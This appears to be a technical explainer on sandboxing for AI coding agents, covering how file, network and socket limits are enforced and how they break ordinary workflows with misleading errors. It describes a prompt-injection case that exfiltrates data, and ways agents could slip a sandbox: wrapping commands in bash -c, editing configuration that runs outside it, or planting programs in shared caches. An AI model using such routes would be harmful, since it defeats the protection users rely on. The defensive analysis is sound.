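# Usability costs of agent sandboxing: broken workflows, silent write failures, and agents continuing after errors

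## What is an agent sandbox, and what does it block?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading their results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex use those tools to edit files, run tests, install packages and fetch web pages, usually on a developer's computer and with the developer's access rights. An agent sandbox is an enforced limit on what the agent's commands can read, write, run or connect to. Typically, the agent may write only in its workspace, usually the project folder, and may contact a few internet hosts or none.

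A sandbox limits the damage from an agent's mistakes, since a wrong delete command can destroy only what it can write to. It also protects against attackers. A coding agent reads a lot of text written by strangers, and some of it may contain instructions aimed at the agent, an attack called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a case where a GitHub issue supplies a command to reproduce a bug, and the command sends the last commit message to the attacker's server. Developers' machines also hold SSH keys, cloud credentials and access tokens. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists three limits as mandatory. The first is on network connections, so that stolen data cannot leave. The second is on writes outside the workspace, where files such as `~/.zshrc` run automatically when the user opens a terminal.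 The third is on writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are, because these can hold commands that often run outside the sandbox. Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits each need the other, because an agent with free network access can send out the SSH keys, and an agent with free file access can escape the sandbox and regain the network.

A sandbox applies its rules to operations regardless of their purpose. If the rules forbid writing to the home directory, the sandbox blocks a test suite from saving a cache file there just as it blocks malware from editing a startup script.

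### The path of one tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test. The model can only produce text, so it writes a structured request to use the shell tool with the command `npm test`. The harness, which is the program around the model, checks the request against the user's permission settings and starts a shell inside the sandbox. The shell starts the test runner, which may start further programs. To open a file or a network connection, any of these programs must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel checks the call against the sandbox's rules. If the rules forbid it, the kernel returns an error number instead of opening the file or connection. A denial is the sandbox's refusal of a single operation, whatever message the agent then sees.

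The program that made the call may print the standard phrase for the error number, print a message of its own, or ignore the error and continue. When it ends, it returns an exit code, which by convention is 0 for success and any other number for failure. The harness adds the exit code, the program's ordinary output and its error output to the conversation as text. The model chooses its next step based on that text. It isn't shown the rule or the refused system call, and to investigate, it has to run more commands under the same limits.

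Much therefore hangs on a few stock phrases, all of them older than AI agents and all with everyday causes:

- `Operation not permitted` (EPERM): the kernel refused the action outright. Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, usually produces this one. So does an attempt to change a file's owner without administrator rights.
- `Permission denied` (EACCES): the process lacks the right to use this path. Landlock, a Linux mechanism, produces it, and so does any file that belongs to another user.
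- `Read-only file system` (EROFS): the path sits on a part of the directory tree that accepts no writes. A sandbox can set that up on purpose, and Linux can also do it to a disk with errors.
- `No such file or directory` (ENOENT): the path does not exist as far as the program can see. The sandbox may have left it out of view, or somebody may have mistyped it.

Errors from blocked network connections are no clearer. Anthropic lists the errors a program gets in Claude Code's sandbox when it tries to open its own connection instead of using the approved route: `Operation not permitted` or `Could not resolve host` on macOS, and `Network is unreachable` or `Temporary failure in name resolution` on Linux. Most developers would read `Temporary failure in name resolution` as a flaky connection. The harness can add missing information. As of October 2026, when the sandbox blocks a network connection,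 Claude Code names the refused host in the command's result, so the model at least learns what it could not reach.

### How the limits work

The products below hand enforcement to the operating system or to a virtual machine, because a harness that only inspects each command before it runs can be bypassed. According to NVIDIA, once a command has started another program, the harness can neither see nor control what that program does. Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example of a rule against commands that begin with `git`, which the agent can get around with `bash -c 'git ...'`, a small script, or Python.

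On macOS, the sandbox is Seatbelt. The harness starts the command through a system program called `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that lists what the command may do with files and the network. The limits cover the command and every process it starts.

Linux has several tools for building a sandbox. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the machine through namespaces, a kernel feature that lets a process have a separate set of directories and network connections. Zed's simplest example gives the command read-only access to the real file system, then runs `echo hello`. Without the first step, even `echo` fails because the program isn't in the sandbox. Landlock restricts which paths a process can access without changing its view of the machine. Seccomp filters system calls by type, so a harness can, for instance, stop a command from opening network sockets.

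Sandbox makers change these parts between releases. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) described Codex on Linux as combining Landlock and seccomp. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115 and now runs it with seccomp. Even if the rule forbidding a write stayed the same, that switch would tend to change the error message from `Permission denied` to `Read-only file system`.

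Containers and virtual machines enclose more. A container has its own files and processes but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel. Docker, the company best known for containers, runs its agent sandboxes in virtual machines, each with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker's container software. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes this as a materially stronger boundary than a container's.

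Several products limit network access with a domain allowlist, a list of the only host names the agent may contact, because allowing or blocking all traffic is often too coarse. A filtering proxy enforces the list. In Claude Code, the proxy runs outside the sandbox, is the command's only route to the network, and checks each requested host name against the list. Programs find the proxy through environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. Curl, npm and git over HTTPS read those variables, but most database drivers do not, so they fail even when the host is on the list. By default the proxy does not decrypt traffic, so it filters connections by host name and not by their contents.

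### Which tools the boundary encloses

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start, but little else. The agent's built-in tools for reading, editing and writing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. According to Anthropic, a rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a path does not stop the built-in Read tool, and the network allowlist does not limit the web-fetching tool. Hooks (scripts the user sets to run on certain events) and local MCP servers (programs that give the agent extra tools) also run outside the sandbox.

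One agent can therefore face two sets of limits in the same session. It may fetch a web page with the built-in tool and then fail to download a file from the same site with `curl`. Success with one tool is poor evidence that the other will work, and the model has to infer this from error messages.

Zed's sandbox similarly covers the terminal and fetch tools but not the edit tool. Codex's sandbox covers more. According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the same boundary applies to built-in file operations and to the commands Codex starts. In Docker Sandboxes, the whole agent runs inside the virtual machine. Claude Code users can also confine the whole process by running it in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. Anthropic advises this for unattended work, for which it considers the shell-only sandbox insufficient. Confining the whole process requires its own setup,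 because the session cannot work unless the user allows access to the model provider's address and the agent's own configuration directories.

### What five products allow by default

Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the defaults of Cursor, another code editor with an agent, and Docker's *Default security posture* describes those of Docker Sandboxes. The table compares them with the other three. The Claude Code row assumes the user has turned on the sandbox, which is off by default. The Cursor row assumes Auto-review, the mode the company has recommended as the default since May 2026.

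| Product | Maker and date | Writable | Readable | Network | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic, October 2026 | Working directory, a per-user temporary directory, any directories the user adds | Whole computer, except certain denied directories | Allowlist starts empty | Prompt for a new host; agent may try to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox |
| Codex | OpenAI, June 2026 | Workspace, including temporary directories such as `/tmp` | Reads need no approval; no default read limit listed | Off | Agent asks for approval to write elsewhere or use the network |
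| Cursor | Cursor, November 2026 | Workspace and system temporary directories | Files outside the workspace too; users can hide some | Built-in list of package and developer hosts, plus the user's own | Agent may rerun the command outside the sandbox after an automatic review |
| Zed | Zed, version 1.14 | Project directories | No read limit listed | None | Agent may request more access and must give a reason |
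| Docker Sandboxes | Docker, November 2026 | Mounted project directory and everything inside the virtual machine | The same, plus a shared store of agent skills; nothing else on the host | No outbound TCP connections without an allow rule | Request fails; the user can add a rule |

Agents can't write to some files inside writable directories, mostly files that could later cause code to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code and Cursor protect Git's configuration and its hooks, which are scripts Git runs during events such as a commit. Codex and Zed make the whole `.git` directory read-only, which blocks ordinary commits, and Zed doesn't let its agent request access to the directory. Docker leaves Git hooks writable.

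The limits on reading are the loosest. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's default leaves credential files readable, and Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* lists `~/.ssh`, where SSH keys are normally stored, as always readable under the default setting. Unless the user adds read rules, both products rely mainly on the network limit to protect against credential theft. Docker's sandbox, by contrast, has no credentials until the user supplies them. A proxy on the host then adds them to outgoing requests, so the agent never sees the raw values.

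An installation of a product may not match the table. For folders under version control, Codex recommends the settings shown, and a read-only mode for other folders. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer profiles that combine file and network rules, but in most setups an old `sandbox_mode` line in any loaded configuration file overrides them. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox by default, but a setting can make it exit instead.

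Sandbox defaults also change over time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* described a default that allowed writes only to the working directory; by October, the temporary directory was writable too. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, the announcement for version 2.0, described a macOS-only sandbox that gave commands no network access. Cursor now allows access to a long list of package hosts by default. A complaint about a blocked install in an early version may therefore have little bearing on the current one.

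### Denials, approval prompts and content filters

With an approval prompt, the user decides whether to allow an action before it runs. If the user declines, the action doesn't run. A sandbox denial happens while a command is running, so earlier steps may already have taken effect. For example, if a script deletes the installed packages and is then blocked from downloading new ones, the project is left with no packages.

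Sandboxes and approval prompts work together, partly because a sandbox lets the harness prompt the user less often. Codex has one setting for what commands can do and another for when the agent must stop and ask. With prompts set to `never`, the sandbox still applies and the agent has to work within it. In Claude Code, a command that contacts an unlisted host can pause mid-run while the user decides whether to allow it. After a failure, the agent may also propose rerunning the command outside the sandbox, unless the user or an administrator has turned that option off.

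In both Claude Code and Cursor, a classifier, a second model that judges whether an action is safe, can decide in the user's place whether to allow it. The classifier judges one action at a time and can allow an unsafe action or block a safe one, as Cursor acknowledges. The sandbox's limits apply to any command that runs inside it, regardless of the classifier's judgment.

A content filter screens the text a user sends to the model or the text the model writes back, and may withhold an answer about, say, a dangerous chemical. Adding a host to the sandbox's allowlist will not remove that refusal, because no system call was involved. Anthropic notes that the user's prompts and the files Claude reads go to the model's provider with or without a sandbox.

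## How do domain allowlists break tasks?

Sometimes a program fails because it needs a host that isn't on the allowlist, and adding the host fixes the problem. In many of the cases below, though, the host was on the list and the program still failed because it bypassed the filtering proxy, used a protocol the proxy does not support, or needed something else that the sandbox blocked.

### How a filtering proxy decides on a request

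Suppose an agent runs `curl https://registry.npmjs.org` inside a sandbox whose only way out is a filtering proxy.

1. Curl connects to the proxy named in `HTTPS_PROXY` instead of the registry.
2. It sends a `CONNECT` request, which names the host and port it wants: `registry.npmjs.org:443`.
3. The proxy compares the name with the allowlist. If nothing matches, it refuses, and curl reports a failed connection.
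4. If an entry matches, the proxy connects to the registry and passes data in both directions.
5. Curl and the registry set up encryption through this tunnel, which hides the rest of the web address and the type of request from the proxy.

*I sandboxed my coding agents. Now I control their network*, by a developer at the software consultancy INNOQ, gives a working configuration for Squid, an open-source proxy. The configuration allows `CONNECT` requests to listed domains on port 443 and denies everything else. Because it accepts only `CONNECT`, a download from a plain `http://` address fails even when the host is listed.

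Programs can bypass the proxy, so the developer also set up a firewall that drops most traffic not addressed to the proxy. Programs that ignore the proxy variables, like the database drivers mentioned earlier, then fail. Gradle, a build tool for Java projects, needed the proxy's address in its own settings file as well as in the environment variables.

Other proxies also decrypt traffic, which can break connections to allowed hosts. Docker's *Network policies* describes a proxy that, as of March 2026, decrypted HTTPS traffic by default and encrypted it again with its own certificate. Programs in the sandbox trust that certificate, except those that use certificate pinning, which means they accept only the certificate they expect from their own server. Those programs reject the connection even though the proxy allows the host. The user then has to list the host a second time, in a bypass setting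 that makes the proxy forward its traffic without decrypting it.

### Git over SSH

Docker's proxy handles HTTP and HTTPS, and the sandbox blocks other outside connections, including raw TCP and UDP. Many developers will run into this limit with Git, which can reach the same repository over HTTPS or SSH. Git uses the proxy when the repository has an HTTPS address, but with an SSH address, `git push` starts the separate `ssh` program, which does not read the proxy variables and tries to look up the host itself.

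Apache Magpie's *Sandbox troubleshooting* lists the error `ssh: Could not resolve hostname github.com`. Adding `github.com` to the allowlist doesn't help because `ssh` doesn't connect through the proxy. The user can switch the repository to an HTTPS address or push from a normal terminal. Magpie is an agent framework for software projects, and its catalogue records failures caused by its Claude Code setup. That setup is stricter than Claude Code's default, notably in hiding most of the home directory, so not every entry applies to an ordinary installation. The SSH problem, though, comes from the proxy rather than the stricter settings.

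On macOS in September 2026, Claude Code did point `ssh` at a more general type of proxy, SOCKS. The push still failed, this time with an error that the proxy required authentication, because the helper program making the connection could not supply the credentials. Even with a working connection, `ssh` may be unable to reach the user's keys, a local socket problem covered in the next section.

The same error can come from a restriction on files. In *Agent-shell sandbox DNS resolution broken*, a user of Cursor 3.1.17 reports that `curl`, `aws`, `docker pull` and other programs failed with `Could not resolve host` on a remote Ubuntu server, even with full network permission. The sandbox had left out the directory holding the server's name-lookup settings, so the standard settings file, `/etc/resolv.conf`, linked to a file that wasn't there. When an agent sees this error, the cause may therefore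 be an outage, a protocol the proxy doesn't carry, or a missing file, and waiting will only help if it's an outage.

### One package, three hosts

Package installations often contact hosts that the user has never heard of. One example is Cypress, a tool for testing web applications in a browser, whose documentation names every host involved. According to Cypress, the npm package contains only a small launcher. After the package is unpacked, a postinstall script downloads the application itself.

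Suppose a user asks an agent in Codex's cloud service to add a browser test for a login page and run it. The user has turned on internet access with OpenAI's "Common dependencies" list, which includes `npmjs.org` but nothing under `cypress.io`. The table checks the hosts listed in Cypress's documentation against that list. The results come from this comparison, not from a recorded run.

| Step | Host | On the list? | Result |
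|---|---|---|---|
| npm downloads the `cypress` package | `registry.npmjs.org` | Yes, under `npmjs.org` | Succeeds |
| Postinstall script requests the right build for the platform | `download.cypress.io` | No | Proxy refuses the connection |
| Script follows a redirect to the application's zip file | `cdn.cypress.io` | No | Script never gets this far |

`download.cypress.io` redirects the script to a file on `cdn.cypress.io`, so the script makes a new request there. The proxy checks this request like any other, and permission for the original host doesn't carry over.

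npm 12, announced in GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), no longer runs install scripts from dependencies by default. The example therefore assumes an older version, or that somebody has allowed the script with `npm approve-scripts`, which GitHub describes in *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026).

In a build log from Red Hat's issue tracker, the script that downloads Cypress 12.17.4 fails with exit code 1 and a message that the app could not be downloaded. The advice in the message is to set `HTTP_PROXY` if the workplace requires a proxy, and otherwise to check the network connection and try again. The cause was a server error. After a sandbox denial, the technical details at the end of the message would differ, but the advice would probably be the same. It would be bad advice, because the script is already using a proxy and trying again would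 get the same refusal.

The message prints the address it tried, so the user can see which host to allow. If the user adds `download.cypress.io` and the agent tries again, the installation reaches the redirect and fails on `cdn.cypress.io`, so the user finds the missing hosts one attempt at a time.

The agent can write the login test but not run it, because `cypress open` and `cypress run` both need the downloaded application. The agent might get past the failed installation by setting `CYPRESS_INSTALL_BINARY=0`, which Cypress provides for skipping the download. The install command then succeeds, but the first test run fails with the error that MikeMcC399 quotes in a GitHub issue: the npm package is installed, but the Cypress binary is missing.

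npm 12 leads to the same place by default, without any blocked request, because the script doesn't run. Cypress's own GitHub Action, a ready-made build step, had to change for this reason. mschile (2026) found that `cypress verify` failed on machines with no saved copy of the application when the package manager skipped the script, and added an explicit `cypress install`. In a sandbox, that command contacts the same two unlisted hosts.

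When all three hosts are allowed, a limit on writes can still stop the installation, because on Linux Cypress saves the application in `~/.cache/Cypress`, outside the workspace.

### Choosing hosts and methods

OpenAI acknowledges that finding the right domains "might take some trial and error". To reduce this, Codex's cloud service lets users start from an empty list, unrestricted access, or the "Common dependencies" list of about 70 domains, mostly package registries, code hosts and the sites of operating systems and programming languages. OpenAI says it will update that list in response to feedback. Setup scripts run with full internet access before the agent takes over, so a project that already uses Cypress can install it then, and the allowlist matters most for packages the agent adds during the task.

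The recommended allowlist for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which GitHub turns on by default, covers similar domains. It also allows the hosts that supply browsers for the Playwright MCP server, a tool that lets an agent operate a web page. This solves the kind of problem Cypress has, but only for that one tool. A public list can't include a company's private package registry, but since April 2026 an administrator has been able to add one to the allowlist for every repository in the organisation at once, according to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026).

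Even an allowlist entry with the correct domain may not match the host a task needs. In GitHub's list, an entry for a domain also covers its subdomains. In Docker's, `example.com` covers only that exact name, and `*.example.com` covers the subdomains but not `example.com` itself. The example policy for package managers in Docker's documentation seems to be wrong for this reason. It allows `*.pypi.org` and `*.rubygems.org`, but by Docker's rules neither entry covers `pypi.org` or `rubygems.org`, the addresses that Python's and Ruby's standard installers contact by default. Docker also warns that this policy would block the agent from reaching its model provider unless the user adds that host too.

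Some allowlists also restrict what a program may do at an allowed host. Codex can limit requests to the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally read data, and block POST and other methods that normally send it. This also blocks some reads, because Git's usual HTTPS protocol uses POST to clone or fetch a repository, and many web services accept read-only queries only by POST. Under this setting, an agent should be able to open a repository's web page but not clone the repository. GitHub's firewall can limit an entry to part of a site, so that a program can download from a registry's `/project-1/` folder but not from `/project-2`.

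INNOQ's developer found the allowlist manageable. It had 12 entries, including package registries for Gradle and npm, and rarely needed changes. To extend it, the developer searched the proxy's log for `TCP_DENIED` to find the refused hosts. But the agents lost web search, because allowing it would have meant disabling the proxy or approving each request. The developer now does that research with chatbots in a browser. This is one person's experience with a stable set of tools. A project that often adds new tools would probably need more entries and more attempts to get the list right.

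### Tests that contact their own server

Many tests start a web server and send it requests at the loopback address, `127.0.0.1`, also called `localhost`. This traffic never leaves the computer, but a network sandbox can block it at two points.

A server must bind to a port before it can accept requests. Magpie reports that newer versions of Claude Code's sandbox block this unless the `allowLocalBinding` setting is on. Without it, binding to any local address fails with `Operation not permitted`. Changing the domain allowlist doesn't help, because the failure occurs before any connection is attempted.

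If the server does start, the test's request to it may go to the proxy, which blocks it because `127.0.0.1` isn't on the allowlist. The test framework may then print `Permission denied`, `Can't assign requested address` or `Address already in use`. Magpie calls the last message a red herring. An agent that takes it literally may look for another process to stop, or move the server to a new port, and get the same error. Adding `localhost` and `127.0.0.1` to the allowlist fixes this without opening a route to the internet. A project may need both settings, and the missing allowlist entry shows up only after the server can start.

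INNOQ's setup avoids the proxy problem by listing both names in `NO_PROXY`, a variable that tells programs which hosts to contact directly. In Docker's sandbox, a service running on the user's computer, outside the virtual machine, needs an allowlist entry with its port number, such as `localhost:1234`.

### The GitHub command-line tool

Agents use `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, to read issues, check test results and open pull requests. Magpie found that `gh` fails on macOS inside Claude Code's sandbox, usually with the error `tls: failed to verify certificate: x509: OSStatus -26276` and sometimes with `HTTP 401: Requires authentication`. In both cases, `gh auth status` shows a healthy login, and the failing command works in a normal terminal.

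On macOS, `gh` relies on system services to verify certificates and to read its access token from the keychain, where macOS stores passwords. The sandbox blocks those services, so `gh` fails even though the certificate and login are valid. If certificate verification fails, `gh` stops. If the token lookup returns nothing, `gh` sends the request without a token and GitHub rejects it. Python's web client gets a normal response through the same proxy, so an agent that tests the connection with Python will correctly conclude that the network is fine, but `gh` will still fail. Magpie found no Claude Code setting that opens these services and no workaround in `gh`. It did not measure the behaviour on Linux.

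Magpie's solution is to run `gh` outside the sandbox by adding `gh *` to Claude Code's list of excluded commands. Whether the exclusion applies depends on how the agent writes the command. Magpie tested most of the cases below on macOS 26 with Claude Code 2.1.278, and the one with backticks on version 2.1.280.

| Shape of the command | Excluded from the sandbox? |
|---|---|
| A single `gh` command, such as `gh api user` with a `--jq` filter | Yes |
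| A `cd` and then a `gh` command, joined by `&&` | Yes |
| Two `gh` commands joined by `&&` | Yes |
| `gh api …` piped into `head -1` | No |
| `gh api …` with its output redirected to a file | No |
| `x=$(gh api …)`, which stores the output in a variable | No |
| `gh pr view` inside a `for` loop | No |
| `gh` started by another program, as in `sh -c 'gh …'` | No |
| Any `gh` command containing a backtick, even in quotes | No |

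The same `gh` request can succeed on its own but fail with a certificate error when the agent pipes the output into `head` to shorten it. The error doesn't indicate that the pipe is the cause. According to Magpie, Anthropic's documentation describes a more lenient rule that checks each part of a command against the exclusion list separately. In practice, one part that wasn't `gh` or `cd` kept the whole command in the sandbox.

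Backticks are a particular problem because Markdown uses them to mark code, so an agent that writes a pull request description directly into the command will often include one. Magpie tells agents to pass the text in a file, to filter output with `gh`'s own `--jq` option instead of a pipe, and to combine many small reads into one query instead of a loop. These habits work, but someone has to teach them to the agent. Each excluded command also runs with the user's full access, so Magpie had to add a path check to its shortcut for saving `gh` output. Without it, the shortcut could have overwritten any file the user can write.

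### A listed host that still needs approval

In May 2026, a user of Cursor 3.4.20 set the agent to run commands automatically in the sandbox, with Cursor's default list of allowed domains. When the user asked it to run `curl apache.org`, Cursor asked for approval even though the domain was on the list. Someone who replied in the thread, *Auto-Run network access `sandbox.json + Defaults` seems to not be working*, reproduced the problem and traced it to the order of two checks.

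Before running a command, Cursor compares the permissions the agent has requested with the user's policy. The agent had requested general network access because a request can't specify a host. The user's policy allowed access only to listed domains, so Cursor treated the broader request as an escalation and asked the user. The domain list applies only once the command is running. The same thing happened with `gh pr list` after the user had added `api.github.com` to the list.

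The domain list still matters for commands the user has approved by name and for connections a command makes while running, such as a package manager's downloads. The reply suggested either allowing all network access, which removes the protection the list provides, or adding the command to a separate list of approved commands. It also referred the problem to Cursor's team but gave no date for a fix. An unnecessary prompt is easier to understand than a misleading certificate error, but it stops the task until someone answers.

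### What the agent learns and what the user learns

Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub's servers and submits its changes as a pull request. When its firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request's description, or to a comment if the pull request already existed. The warning includes the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. A Japanese user's post, *GitHub Copilot Coding AgentのFirewall設定* (2025), quotes the start of the warning: "I tried to connect to the following addresses, but was blocked by firewall rules".

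That shows the user what to add to the allowlist. GitHub's documentation doesn't describe what the agent receives when the block happens, but it may be very little, judging by a separate GitHub product, the *Agentic Workflow Firewall*. This firewall runs agents in a container and automatically redirects their web traffic to a filtering proxy, even when a program ignores proxy settings. In its demonstration, a `curl` command to an unlisted host fails with a connection timeout, and the proxy logs the decision to block the host. An agent that reads only the command's output would have no reason to suspect a firewall and might well try again.

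*Enhance firewall blocked domains footer with fix snippet and docs link* (pelikhan, 2026) added a ready-made allowlist entry and a link to instructions to the notice of blocked domains shown to users of GitHub Agentic Workflows. Docker's sandbox keeps a log for the user that lists each blocked host, the rule that applied and the number of attempts. Claude Code, as described earlier, names the refused host to the agent as well as the user.

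Copilot's warning also has gaps. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. A download that worked during setup may therefore fail when the agent repeats it. The person who reads the warning may be unable to act on it, because an organisation's owners can stop repositories from adding their own hosts.

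## How do limits on files and local services break tasks?

Development tools routinely need files and services outside the project folder. Git reads the author's name and email address from the home directory, package managers keep downloads in a cache that several projects share, and programs that sign commits or build containers often use a background service. A sandbox that confines commands to the workspace blocks some or all of this access.

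By default, Claude Code lets sandboxed commands read most of the computer, so file failures mostly involve writes. Anthropic names `kubectl`, `terraform` and `npm` as tools that may need to write outside the permitted directories, and recommends allowing the specific path instead of running the whole tool outside the sandbox. Apache Magpie's stricter *Secure agent setup* also limits reads. It gives a reason for each part of the home directory that stays open, so it is a fair list of what ordinary development needs.

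| What the task needs | Where it is | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Git settings | `~/.gitconfig`, `~/.config/git/` | The author's name and email address |
| Caches | `~/.cache/` | Downloads, logs and saved results of Python tools |
| Installed tools | `~/.local/bin/`, `~/.local/share/uv/` | Programs and Python interpreters installed with uv, a package manager |
| Docker's programs | `~/.docker/bin/`, `~/.docker/cli-plugins/` | The `docker` command and its plug-ins; the rest of `~/.docker` holds login tokens and stays hidden |
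| Signing keys | `~/.gnupg/`, one public key file in `~/.ssh/` | Signed commits |

Only the cache directory is writable. Sandbox makers also build in a few exceptions. Git lets one repository have several working directories, called worktrees, and a commit in any of them writes to the main copy's `.git` directory, which is outside the agent's workspace. Claude Code's sandbox therefore allows writes there, except to Git's hooks and configuration.

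A sandbox can block a path because someone chose to block it, because nobody thought to allow it, or because the sandbox has a defect, and the error rarely shows which.

### One signed commit, four possible denials

A signed commit carries a cryptographic signature that lets other people check whose key approved it. Suppose a developer on a Mac signs with an SSH key whose private half is on a hardware key, a small device that signs only when someone touches it. The developer uses Magpie's setup with Claude Code. When the agent runs `git commit`, these steps should follow:

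1. Git starts the signing program. Normally this is `ssh-keygen`, but here it is a wrapper script from Magpie that goes with a full-screen reminder to touch the key.
2. The signing program reads the public key file named in Git's settings, to find out which key to use.
3. It connects to the key agent, a background program that can reach the private key. The connection goes through a Unix socket, an address in the file system that programs on the same machine use to exchange data.
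4. A helper process displays the reminder, the developer touches the key, and the key signs.
5. Git saves the commit.

The sandbox can block any of the first four steps, and Apache Magpie lists a different error for each. The last column of the table gives a plausible but hypothetical misreading of each message.

| Step | What the sandbox blocks | Line in the output | Plausible misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
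| Start the program | Reading the wrapper in `~/.claude/scripts/` | `cannot exec '…': Operation not permitted` | The script isn't executable |
| Read the public key | Opening the `.pub` file in `~/.ssh/` | `Couldn't load public key …: No such file or directory` | Somebody moved or deleted the key |
| Reach the key agent | Connecting to its socket | `No private key found for public key …` | The private key is lost |
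| Show the reminder | Writing a state file in `/tmp` | `agent refused operation` | The key agent or the hardware key rejected the request |

All four end with `fatal: failed to write commit object`, which sounds like damage to the repository.

The wrapper fails because the user's global Git settings include its path, so the agent's Git also tries to start it, but the sandbox hides the directory it is in. The user can normally fix this by allowing the script and the link that points to it. But some developers keep such scripts in a separate repository to share them between machines, and fill `~/.claude/scripts/` with links to them. The sandbox checks the scripts' real location, so the user has to allow that too. Until then, Git can start the wrapper, but `bash` gives an error instead.

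When the sandbox blocks access to the public key, the error message depends on the program. `head` fails with `Operation not permitted`, while `ssh-keygen` reports the file as missing. *Secure agent setup — how it works* explains that bubblewrap leaves hidden paths out of the command's view, so on Linux both programs would probably report the file as missing. A commit that fails because the key is blocked does so in well under a second, while one waiting for a touch takes about 15 seconds to give up. A public key isn't secret, so Magpie allows that one file and keeps the rest of `~/.ssh/` closed.

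Access to the socket is harder to fix. On macOS it requires two permissions, one to read the socket's path and another to connect. With only the first, the socket file is visible, but `ssh-keygen` can't reach the private key through it and reports that there isn't one. On Linux, newer versions of Claude Code use a seccomp filter that stops a command from creating any Unix socket, regardless of path. Magpie's developers allowed reads and writes in both directories that GnuPG, another signing program, uses for its keys and sockets, but the signed commit still failed with `No agent running`.

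The only setting that turns off the Linux filter is `allowAllUnixSockets`, which opens every socket the sandbox can see. Magpie uses it only alongside rules that hide dangerous sockets. The alternative is to make signed commits outside the sandbox. In June 2026 Anthropic listed the filter as an optional component on Linux, so two machines with identical settings could behave differently.

`git push` over SSH can depend on the same socket. If the push gets past the network limits described earlier, a blocked key agent can produce `Permission denied (publickey)`, an error that usually means the server rejected the user's key.

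The reminder failed because Magpie's own helper kept its state in `/tmp` on macOS, where the sandbox blocked it from writing. No reminder appeared, so nobody touched the key, and the key agent eventually stopped waiting. The output includes the name of the blocked file, but the message after it gives the key agent as the cause. Magpie has since fixed this by moving the state to `~/.cache/`.

As with the Cypress hosts, each of these problems can hide the next. Once a user allows the wrapper, they run into the missing public key, and after allowing the key, they run into the socket problem.

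### Temporary files

Many programs write temporary files without telling the user. On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox makes the shared `/tmp` directory read-only, except for a scratch directory for each user, such as `/tmp/claude-1000`. The sandbox sets `TMPDIR` to that scratch directory, and most programs then write their temporary files there.

Tasks can break when something clears or changes `TMPDIR`, such as a login shell, a Makefile that resets its environment, or a command run through `env -i`. Programs then fall back to `/tmp`, and `mktemp -d` fails with `Read-only file system`. Python's temporary-file functions fail the same way. Setting `TMPDIR` again where it was lost fixes the problem and needs no extra permission. Magpie advises against making all of `/tmp` writable, because other programs keep files there, sometimes with credentials in them. Codex and Cursor do allow writes to the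 system's temporary directories, so this failure should be rarer with them.

Sessions in different projects share the scratch directory, so two agents can overwrite each other's files if they pick the same name. Magpie used to recommend setting a separate `TMPDIR` for each project in Claude Code's project settings, but Claude Code accepts the setting and then overrides it with its own value. The only sign of the override is that the configured directory exists but stays empty. Magpie now tells agents to choose unique file names or to use the separate directory that each session also gets.

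### Caches and installed tools

In Magpie's setup, an agent may run `uv run pytest` and get `command not found: uv`, although uv is installed and works in the user's terminal. The error occurs because uv is in `~/.local/bin/`, inside the hidden home directory, so reinstalling it is the wrong fix, though an obvious one to try. If the agent runs uv by its full path, uv starts but then fails to write its cache.

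Magpie had allowed these directories in the settings file that a project's contributors share through Git, but Claude Code did not apply the entries from that file. It does apply the same entries from the user's own settings or the project's untracked local settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, however, Claude Code combines the lists from all the settings files. Magpie treats the mismatch as behaviour that may change, and works around it with a script that copies the paths into the local file. The script has to run outside the sandbox, because the sandbox rightly forbids commands to edit its settings.

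The same behaviour can hide the project itself. An example in Anthropic's documentation blocks reads of the home directory and reopens the project with the entry `.` (the current directory). Apache Magpie found that Claude Code dropped this entry for reads but kept it for writes. In a freshly cloned repository, the agent could change files it could not read, and a basic command such as `git rev-parse --git-dir` failed with `Operation not permitted`. Magpie's script works around this too by adding the project's full path to the local settings.

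Tool installation differs because Magpie blocks the write on purpose. `uv python install` and `uv tool install` fail with `Operation not permitted` on macOS and `Read-only file system` on Linux. Both commands write to `~/.local/share/uv/`, which holds interpreters and tools that the user's terminal, hooks and MCP servers also run outside the sandbox. If a sandboxed command could write there, malicious code could replace the Python interpreter and run with full access when the user next started Python.

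The agent can still use whatever is already installed, but the sandbox can also block commands that don't look like installations. If a project requires Python 3.13 and the machine has only 3.12, `uv run pytest` tries to download the newer version into the protected directory. The write is denied, so the tests don't run, and the user has to install that version from a terminal. Pointing uv at a writable directory would avoid the error, but the agent could then modify the tools there, which would defeat the protection if anything outside the sandbox ran them.

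Caches can carry code across the sandbox boundary in the same way. The `uvx` command runs programs straight from uv's cache, so if both sides shared a cache, a sandboxed command could plant a program that later runs outside the sandbox. Magpie gives each side its own cache. The user's uv configuration file names a second, protected cache directory, and the sandbox hides that file. Outside the sandbox, uv uses the protected cache. Inside, it silently skips the file it cannot read and uses its default cache. Magpie also splits the storage of prek, a program that runs checks before each commit. This adds little work, since prek's environments are rebuilt only once, on the first sandboxed run after the change.

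### More read access, and no working commands

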